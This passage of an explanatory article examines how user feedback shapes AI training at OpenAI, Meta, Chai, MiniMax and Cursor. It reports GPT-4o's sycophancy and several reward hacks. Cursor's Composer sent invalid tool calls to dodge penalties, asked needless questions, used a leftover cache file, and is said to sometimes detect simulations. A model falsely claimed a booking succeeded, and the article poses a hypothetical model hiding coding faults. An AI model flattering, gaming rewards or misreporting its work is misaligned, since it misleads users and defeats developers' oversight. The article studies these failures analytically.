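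Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI said the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

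Withdrawing HH didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GG came before the new thumbs reward, so that reward can't be the only cause of the flattery.

### How a second reward changes the outcome

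Suppose the café owner's plan draws two possible replies. The honest one gets 0.70 from a separate rater and 0.60 from him, and the flattering one gets 0.45 and 0.72. These scores are invented. If his score has weight *w* and the rater's has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest reply = 0.70 − 0.10*w*

flattering reply = 0.45 + 0.27*w*

They are equal when *w* = 0.25 / 0.37, or about 0.68. Above that, the flattering reply wins.

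The shift from honesty to flattery around 0.68 is gradual, however. Suppose the developer penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. If training works perfectly, each reply's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. In the table, β is 0.1, these are the only two replies, and both were equally likely at the start.

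| Weight on the user's score | Honest reply's total | Flattering reply's total | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 61% |

At a weight of 0.4, the honest reply still scores higher, but the model flatters more than three times as often as it would without the user's score. A weaker penalty would make the shares more extreme on either side of a weight of 0.68.

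Two changes that look tolerable separately can also cause trouble together, and OpenAI thinks this happened. Suppose that memory lets the model praise something the man really did, such as running a profitable market stall last summer. The rater is less likely to recognise this as flattery, and gives the reply 0.64 instead of 0.45. Memory alone would make 35% of replies flattering, and giving the user's score a weight of 0.4 would alone make 27% flattering. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 0.672 against 0.66 for the other reply, and the model gives it 53% of the time. OpenAI hasn't said whether memory contributed in this way.

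### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI didn't publish the weights or the scores. It didn't say how it turned votes into a reward, how many votes it used, or how long the A/B tests ran. It also didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much of the flattery that reward caused.

OpenAI also didn't say who or what supplied the primary reward signal. It could have come from a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, an AI grader applying OpenAI's published rules, or a combination. It seems likely that the signal came from raters other than users, human or AI, since OpenAI credits it with restraining flattery, but users may also have contributed. If it did come from separate raters, the episode is evidence that such a signal restrains flattery until the developer weakens its influence.

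Thumbs votes had certainly influenced GPT-4o before April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two explanations, describes them as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models, but the second post describes the reward based on them as an addition. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used votes in some other way, such as choosing training examples. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, without separating the raters.

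The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes the Journal as reporting that the method was called LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization". People involved in the training told the newspaper that ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day, and that prerelease versions trained heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. If so, OpenAI learned what users liked from their choices without making the model much more capable.

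### Approval can enter through the launch decision

User approval can lead a developer to launch a more flattering model even if it has no weight in the reward, because the developer may still use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains two candidates only on separate raters' scores, and by chance one flatters in 10% of its replies and the other in 30%. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of honest replies and 72% of flattering ones, so they approve of 61.2% of the first candidate's replies and 63.6% of the second's. With 10,000 votes on each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the 2.4-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer launches the more flattering model because users prefer it.

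The effect can accumulate over successive updates, and OpenAI released five major ones to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. Suppose a developer tests five candidates for each update and the most flattering one always wins. If the candidates' rates of flattery vary around the previous winner's with a standard deviation of three percentage points, each round adds about 3.5 points, because the highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. After five rounds, a model that began with 8% flattering replies would have about 25%, close to the result of giving the user's score a weight of 0.4. This overstates the effect, since candidates also differ in accuracy and speed, and each new round of training on raters' scores would reduce flattery again.

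An average approval rate can also hide harm to a few people, as it would in the therapy experiment, where only 2% of users were gameable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 100,000 users would include only about 70 such people.

### The long-term satisfaction remedy

In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Collecting users' ratings later, as in *RLHS*, lets a developer penalize advice whose faults take time to show.

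But waiting also gives the model more time to raise its ratings by influencing him. Suppose flattery again gains 0.12 at once and he has 20 more conversations with the model over the next month. If he finds out that the praise was empty, he rates each one 0.05 lower, so the flattery loses 0.88 in total. If he doesn't, he trusts the model more and rates each one 0.02 higher, so it gains 0.52. Adding up the ratings over the month discourages flattery if more than 37% of users in his position find out. If fewer than 29% do, it encourages flattery more than the immediate rating alone does.

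The remedy should therefore work best on advice with visible results, such as a recipe or a repair, and worst on beliefs and relationships, where the user may never clearly find out whether the model was right. For example, a user who has been convinced by the model that he is a misunderstood genius may remain satisfied for years.

Much depends on whether the developer uses long-term satisfaction as a reward in training or only to choose between finished models, which influences the models' behavior less. OpenAI didn't say which it meant.

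OpenAI's statements about measuring satisfaction are mixed. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares more about whether users do what they came for than about how long they spend, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on daily returns, but a return visit is a poor test of usefulness, since a user may also come back because he has become dependent on the model.

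Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives another reason for caution. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more. But a developer that treats frequent use as a sign of success would count many of the people who are doing worst as successes.

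GPT-4o had very loyal users. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, they protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February 2026, when, according to Fortune (2026), about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. One of them told the Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. That month a judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't have determined from users' loyalty alone which of them the model was helping.

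### Training against flattery

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, describe known limitations when it released updates and let volunteers try some models early.

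OpenAI then changed the training for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ones and used the score as a reward signal. In the café example, the flattering reply leads by 0.046 when the user's score has a weight of 0.8. A penalty of 0.1 for flattery would put the honest reply ahead again. A developer can therefore keep learning from user approval if it can recognize and penalize the flattery that approval encourages.

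OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new default model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI also checked a random sample of responses from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. This added a direct measure of flattery to A/B testing, which had missed the problem in April. OpenAI didn't say how common flattery had been before, or whether people or AI graders assigned the sycophancy scores used in training. Penalising flattery in training works only when the scorer recognises it, and an AI judge failed to detect the subtler steering in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues.

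Outside researchers have also found improvements. A study from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Journal report. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

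User behaviour still had a role in GPT-5, but a smaller one. OpenAI continuously trains the system's router, which decides which model answers each message, on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. The router could learn to send people to whichever model they find more agreeable, though this training can't make the models themselves more flattering.

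### Renewed interest in user signals

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This target was consistent with OpenAI's statement in August that it didn't measure success by time spent, but it still gave employees a reason to favour whatever brought people back.

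In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that his memo asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users rather than professionals' evaluations of the responses. They also report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on these signals. Using them had raised the number of daily users on OpenAI's internal dashboards.

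The memo is the clearest evidence that OpenAI wanted user approval to count for more after the GPT-4o episode, but it doesn't show how much the weights changed, or whether OpenAI used the signals in the reward, in selecting examples or in choosing which model to launch.

OpenAI's technical documents from 2026 describe safer uses of its users' data. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often it would produce forbidden content, using a sample of real conversations with identifying details removed. Users didn't judge the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update of ChatGPT's default models, describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. An AI grader with web access, rather than the users, checks the new model's answers. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on these prompts than the previous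 default.

The same card includes tests of mental health conversations and emotional reliance, but none is labelled a test of sycophancy. It also describes a launch decision relevant to the promises of 2025. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the updated Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its online experiments, launched the model, and said it would look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

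In May 2025 OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements even when A/B tests looked good. The August 2026 case was different because the online experiments tracked harmful responses instead of approval, and the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult. OpenAI had also never said how large a decline should stop a launch. Still, conversations about self-harm are rare, so an online experiment can easily miss a change in how a model handles them. In October, according to Digital Trends, OpenAI said its newer models were roughly 99% compliant in long simulated conversations about self-harm, so it must have used a different test or a later version than in August.

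## Meta's engagement-trained characters and their paid annotators

If user signals replace paid raters anywhere, a likely place is a product that exists to keep people chatting, such as Meta's AI Studio. Since July 2024, it has let people on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web create characters and talk to them, mostly for entertainment and company. No program can check whether a character's reply was right, but millions of users show by their behaviour whether they enjoyed it. *CharacterFlywheel*, published by Meta's developers in March 2026, describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters. The developers' stated goal was to raise engagement, yet they kept paid annotators' judgements as the primary reward signal.

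### One development cycle

Meta built each version by tuning its open model Llama 3.1 70B on new data. Each cycle began with users' conversations with the current version. Automatic filters removed any that broke privacy or safety rules, and clustering removed near-duplicates. The developers then adjusted the mix so that at least 10% of the samples were opening exchanges and no character supplied more than 3% of the conversations.

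Annotators judged replies in two ways. In static annotation, they read someone else's conversation and judged the last reply. In interactive annotation, they chatted with a character and judged its replies after each turn. In both, a main task was to rank pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Annotators also marked replies that refused a harmless request or repeated a stock phrase, and rewrote poor ones.

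Meta used the rankings to train a reward model, which it calls the preference model. It also trained smaller models on users' behaviour to predict, for example, whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up.

Meta then tuned the chat model in three stages. It first trained the model to imitate good replies, then ran a small round of preference training to make urgent fixes to safety and style, and finally used reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model received part of a real conversation and wrote only the next reply, which the preference model scored.

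Before a release, the developers calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the preference model ranked the new version's reply above the old version's. Finally, they ran a seven-day A/B test with real users, typically sending 10% of traffic to each version.

Meta had to keep paying for annotation because the preference model went out of date quickly. A model trained on labels up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in the next three batches of interactive chats with 50% to 51% accuracy, no better than chance. Adding each new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to between 63% and 67%.

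### Breadth and depth

Meta measured engagement in two ways:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of the share of days on which they engaged

depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all

An appendix suggests that "engagement" in the second formula means messages sent. Breadth and depth can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people get the old version for a week, and 40 of them each send 30 messages over two days. Breadth is 80 / 700, or 11.4%, and depth is 30. Another 100 people behave the same way with the new version, except that four more of them each have one chat of five messages. Breadth rises by 5%, but depth falls by 7.6% to 27.7, although nobody is chatting less.

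The table gives results for the eight versions Meta tested after the public launch. The last two columns are win rates on conversations with the public and on "internal" ones, which came from Meta's staff and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
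| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta says in its summary that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but the figures show six. Only four of those six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by more than the margin of error. The two headline gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

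Multiplying the eight changes together gives a rise of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. That assumes every gain lasted, but some of the interest in a new version may wear off after a seven-day test ends. Some of the gains also had little to do with ratings. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and letting them send pictures unasked was the main reason for the rise in version 10.

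Users contributed a great deal just by supplying prompts, without rating anything. Meta's developers trained the same model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from older versions. Training on the newer prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. That gain in depth is larger than the gains from five of the eight releases.

### Why Meta didn't train directly on user signals

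The developers preferred annotators because user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, and because they could control what annotators saw. For example, they discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model wouldn't learn to favour long or emoji-heavy replies. A developer can't show users such well-matched pairs in ordinary use.

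Meta tested models trained on five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It found four biases in these models that a chat model could exploit if it trained on them directly.

The first comes from delayed feedback. A character asked to plan a birthday party might first ask how old the child is. Users tend not to reward such questions, but they do give a thumbs-up to the plan that follows. A model trained on those votes learns to favor long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer good.

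The second is users' habit of giving a thumbs-up at friendly endings, which teaches the model that people like pleasantries and flattery. Meta's developers compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

Third, the proportion of positive votes differs between uses such as romantic role-play and making pictures. If 90% of votes on pictures and 50% of votes on romance are positive, and the two uses get equal numbers of votes, a model can predict 70% of the votes by recognising the use, without judging the quality of any reply.

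The last bias comes from earlier turns. A model can predict the next vote from whether the user was already delighted or annoyed, and it learned to rely on that more than on the reply.

The first two biases favour the wrong reply to a given message, while the others mostly raise or lower the scores of every possible reply to it together. The training method Meta settled on compares several replies to the same message, so much of the error from the second group should cancel out, though it can still mislead developers about how well a model scores replies. The error may not cancel out when a reply changes the situation. If pictures get more thumbs-ups than romance, a character might learn to offer a picture in the middle of a love scene.

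Meta did find a use for two of the signals, continuing to chat and thumbs-up. In a small study, the models that predicted them mostly agreed with the preference model about which version was better. The developers used their scores to help choose examples for the imitation stage. A model wrote several replies to a user's message, the reward models ranked them, and the best one became a training example if its score was high enough. (One passage of *CharacterFlywheel* also describes user signals as a secondary part of the reward, but the detailed discussion limits them to this selection.)

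Selection limits how much harm a bad signal can do in one round, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. Suppose a model flatters in 1% of its replies and writes four replies to each message. Even if users' approval alone decided the ranking and always favoured flattery, only 3.9% of the selected replies would be flattering. But if each new version learned only from the previous one's selected replies, that share would rise to 15% after two rounds, 47% after three and 92% after four. Meta mixed in other training data and also used the preference model in the ranking, both of which would slow this increase.

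### The failure of version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, had the best result yet from the preference model, winning 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, while most other versions won between 50% and 67%. But with real users, depth fell by 2.9%. Breadth hardly changed, so an influx of casual users probably doesn't explain the fall.

The developers concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the preference model. Training had pushed it towards kinds of reply that the preference model scored unreliably. They had a warning, because version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons on internal conversations.

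Across versions with win rates of 52% to 68% on user conversations, the gain in breadth rises fairly steadily with win rate, from −0.4% to 8.8%. At a win rate of 70.7%, the gain drops to almost nothing. A higher score from the reward model meant a more engaging model only up to a point.

Meta's remedy was to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The evidence for that limit is weak. Version 11 had already exceeded it and gained 18.2% in depth, and version 14, released after the failure, reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 percentage points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version, though one failure isn't enough to establish a rule.

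The preference model learned from annotators' rankings, so this was a failure of training on paid raters. Meta also cites version 12 as a reason for not training directly on user signals, but it doesn't say that it used those signals as a reward for that version. Version 12 is better evidence that any reward model fails if a developer optimises too hard against it. The A/B test of user behaviour confirmed the failure.

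### Separate raters with an engagement target

Meta had paid annotators, rather than users, compare replies. This protected users from flattery less than it could have, because Meta asked the annotators which reply was more engaging, and that may be the flattering one. In the café example, a separate rater asked which reply would keep the owner talking might reasonably choose praise over candour. Training would then reward flattery even though the rater hadn't been flattered.

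Whether the raters are also the model's users determines whom it has an incentive to influence, and the raters' instructions determine what it learns to do. If raters score a reply by predicting whether it will keep someone chatting, training rewards the reply for its expected effect on what the user does later, even though the method otherwise credits each reply alone.

Some of Meta's annotators chatted with the characters themselves, so they were also users. This matters less than it might seem. When an annotator ranks two replies to the same message, anything the character said earlier has already affected her mood, so it can't favour either reply. She is also a trained worker following guidelines, and probably less likely than some of the public to be lonely or to depend on the character. Flattery within a reply can still influence her ranking.

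Meta then chose between finished models partly by whether people came back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It also ran A/B tests on individual choices, including the picture features, the source of prompts and the reinforcement learning method (the one it adopted raised breadth by 1.5%). User behaviour therefore influenced both how Meta trained its models and which ones it launched, although it had little or no direct part in the reward.

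A character that persuaded a lonely user to phone a friend instead of chatting would do worse in such tests. Meta screened new versions with safety classifiers and adversarial testing before release, and it tracked replies for problems such as needless refusals and broken formatting. However, none of the response measures it lists covers sycophancy or emotional dependence. One of them, positive sentiment, rose from 47% of replies in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which Meta counts as an improvement. Some of the rise may be a real improvement, since early versions often lectured people, but praise for a bad business plan would also raise the figure.

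Styles can also spread without being rewarded. In one experiment, the developers removed emojis from replies before scoring them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations.

Some public criticism of Meta's chatbots has concerned who the characters are and what they will say. GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* describes complaints in January 2025 about AI-generated personalities on Facebook and Instagram, including one that claimed to be a Black queer mother. A Meta vice president had just told the Financial Times that he expected AI characters to have profiles and post alongside people, as part of a plan to make the platforms "more entertaining and engaging".

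Later criticism concerns a different product, Muse, a free assistant that Meta launched in September 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*). IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* describes an investigation by 404 Media, in which Muse first declined to impersonate an adult performer and then played a near-copy of her under another name. Meta replied that the app is for adults and that it doesn't block legal adult behaviour. Neither dispute is about training on engagement, but the second shows that a character can give a user what he wants while harming someone else. Neither an engagement measure nor the user's own rating would record that harm.

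### What companion-app developers have published

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional friends and characters, went further than Meta in using users' behaviour as the score. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes training a small reward model on 50 million partial conversations from the app, without paid raters. A reply counted as good if, for example, the user kept chatting after it or didn't ask for a replacement. The chat model wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. Chai didn't use reinforcement learning, so the chat model itself stayed the same.

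The researchers compared three versions of the reward model with having none, in a 30-day A/B test on new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. Rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so a developer optimising only for length would have chosen the worst of the three for retention. In other tests, star ratings were much less useful for lengthening conversations, perhaps because 84% of them were the maximum four stars.

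Chai's continuation label counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, so it penalizes a character for saying good night, even at a sensible hour. Meta's thumbs-up signal has the opposite bias and overrates such farewells. Using both signals, as Meta did when selecting examples, may cancel some of this bias.

MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, ended up with an approach closer to Meta's. In January 2026 it reported that training directly on raw likes or time spent pushed its models towards "clickbait" or a bland average. It now pays a large team of annotators to use the live product as stand-ins for ordinary users. It collects their likes, regenerated replies and session times, corrects for differences between annotators, and discards any signal attached to a poor-quality reply. The training signal still comes from people using the product,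 but those people are employees or contractors.

MiniMax also found that session time predicted satisfaction better than the number of turns. Its users often asked for another reply at emotional high points, such as a confession of love, because they wanted the moment to be perfect. Chai counted every such request as a failure, but its reward model still improved retention, so the signal must be accurate often enough to be useful.

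Even A/B tests were sometimes a poor guide for MiniMax. People who had talked to the same character for months disliked any change in its voice, and some switched back to the old model even when the new one was better by MiniMax's own measures. Since 2024 the company has relied more on simulated conversations of 100 turns, in which an AI grader looks for clear errors, such as a character forgetting who it is. Users mostly agree that these are errors, though they may disagree about what makes a good reply.

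## Cursor's training on what programmers keep and reject

Cursor trains the AI models in its code editor on what programmers do with the code those models write. Its account of this is the clearest published case of live training on users' reactions. A programmer usually finds out whether a piece of code works, whereas two users of a role-play app may never agree about which reply was better.

### Rewarding accepted suggestions

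Cursor's Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its predictions.

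Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter for this. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

Cursor trained the Tab model itself instead, using reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

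0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size, since otherwise a closing bracket would get the same reward as ten correct lines.

The algorithm needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor repeatedly releases a new version, collects reactions and updates the model. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the higher rate came from making fewer unwanted ones. If the old accept rate had been 30%, rejections would have fallen by about 30%.

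Unlike chat data, Cursor's data doesn't depend on the few users who vote, because programmers accept or reject every suggestion they see. A rejection is also clearer negative feedback than an uncopied chat reply, because the programmer saw the suggestion and did something else.

### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole requests by reading files, editing code and running commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar training method for Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They chose it because Cursor can simulate a computer much more accurately than the person using it, and live training doesn't require a simulated person. Each training cycle has five steps.

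1. Software in the editor records how programmers respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to calculate how to adjust the model, and makes the adjustments.
4. It tests the new version for significant declines, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
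5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the reactions concern the version Cursor is about to update. With older data, training could more easily push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The signal is still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor reported the following results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5 among people who let the editor choose the model for them.

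| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The gains are modest, and Cursor gave no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 70% of edits stayed in the code before the training, 71.6% would stay after it. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they show that the training changed the behaviour Cursor targeted, but they aren't independent evidence of better code. Faster replies may explain some of the fall in complaints.

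Frequent releases also make a slow decline harder to spot. If each update lowered a test score by 0.1 points, nobody would notice the drop from one version to the next, but at one update every five hours the loss would reach about 14 points in a month. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer edits files and runs commands through tool calls, structured instructions that the editor's software carries out. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 30% chance of succeeding. A real attempt gets −0.4 on average, so an invalid call, which gets no reward, is better. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

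In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depends on its edits and it can't lose points for code it hasn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't penalise every question. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Cursor doesn't explain, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of edits dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share of edits.

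Meta had the opposite problem, since users of its characters tended to reward the answer that followed a clarifying question but not the question itself. Crediting a question with the success of the later edit or answer could fix both errors, but that would be conversation credit, which gives the model an incentive to influence later ratings.

### Do real users expose reward hacks sooner?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including flaws in how Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. They argue, however, that cheating is harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, while real users trying to get something done are less forgiving. They say each attempted hack therefore helps reveal a problem that Cursor can fix.

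Cursor's own examples give this claim limited support. Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, but it doesn't say how it discovered the broken calls. Monitoring also works in simulations. While training the next model, Composer 2, on simulated sessions, Cursor saw it write long stretches of reasoning in code comments, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company added rewards to correct such habits when necessary. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model found the signature of a deleted function in a leftover cache file. AI monitoring tools helped Cursor find the problem.

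Live training removes cheats that exploit a simulation's flaws, because a programmer who wants a new feature has no deleted copy of it for the model to find. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there to earn more reward.

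Jackson and colleagues also assume that the reward captures what users want, which isn't true when a model hacks the reward. Users will probably notice a model that keeps asking questions, but they may not notice one that quietly deletes a failing test. A hack in live training also reaches customers before anyone fixes it, whereas a hack in a simulation wastes computing time.

### Why a kept edit says more than a thumbs-up

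A kept edit is an implicit signal, but it is closer to an outcome than a thumbs-up is. The programmer wanted working code and now has code in the project. They can run it, many can read it, and they will have to deal with the problems if it is wrong. The café owner who gives a thumbs-up to praise for his business plan can't check that praise for months.

Cursor also usually gets the signal within an hour of the edit, and the signal applies to particular lines of code. Programmers don't have to press a feedback button, because the signal is whether they keep the edit.

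Cursor doesn't train on the work of customers who switch on its Privacy Mode. A user in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)* quotes the company as saying that more than half of its users have done so. If these users are mostly professionals at large companies, Composer learns too little from the kind of work they do.

A model trained on which edits programmers keep gains less from flattery than a chat model does, because praise can't make a faulty program run. The model can more easily influence whether programmers send dissatisfied follow-ups. A confident, friendly summary may stop a programmer from complaining even if the code is no better, and someone who gives up in frustration may not send a follow-up at all.

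### Code that only looks finished

Influencing users can still increase the model's reward when they judge the code before its faults appear. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that handles refunds, and the model can't get refunds in foreign currencies to work. It could say so and deliver the rest, or it could hide the error by having the program record those refunds as zero. If 60% of users given the honest, incomplete version keep it for an hour, and 85% of those given the other version do, a reward based on that first hour favours hiding the error.

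If Cursor waited a month to check whether users had kept an edit, the result would depend on how many of them had discovered the fault. If those users removed the code and everyone who kept the honest version still had it, hiding the fault would earn more reward unless more than 29% of the users who kept the faulty version discovered it. Cursor hasn't said how long an edit must survive to count as kept.

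People who can't read code are the least likely to notice that it mishandles foreign refunds, and the model's own explanation may persuade them that the work is complete. Similarly, in an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model claimed to have made a restaurant booking after the tool had failed. Automatic tests can catch this fault only if somebody has written a test for foreign refunds, and a model that writes its own tests could leave that case out.

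### Why simulated tasks remain the main method

Jackson and colleagues write that simulated coding environments are the main way to train models like Composer and have worked very well. Cassano says live training can't create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer 2, calls live training the "cherry on top".

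Live training is also inefficient. Computers sit idle while Cursor waits for users to react, and the model normally gets only one attempt at each request. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the algorithm can learn what separated them from the rest, because the task was identical. If a single live attempt fails, the model may have performed badly or the task may have been too hard, and Cursor needs many more examples to tell which.

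The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice, with smaller rewards for qualities such as style and communication. It doesn't list users' reactions as a reward. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Further pre-training and reinforcement learning in simulation raised the model's CursorBench score from 36.0% to 61.3%. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, some of which used a program's tests as the reward. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that the company otherwise used the same training method as for Composer 2.

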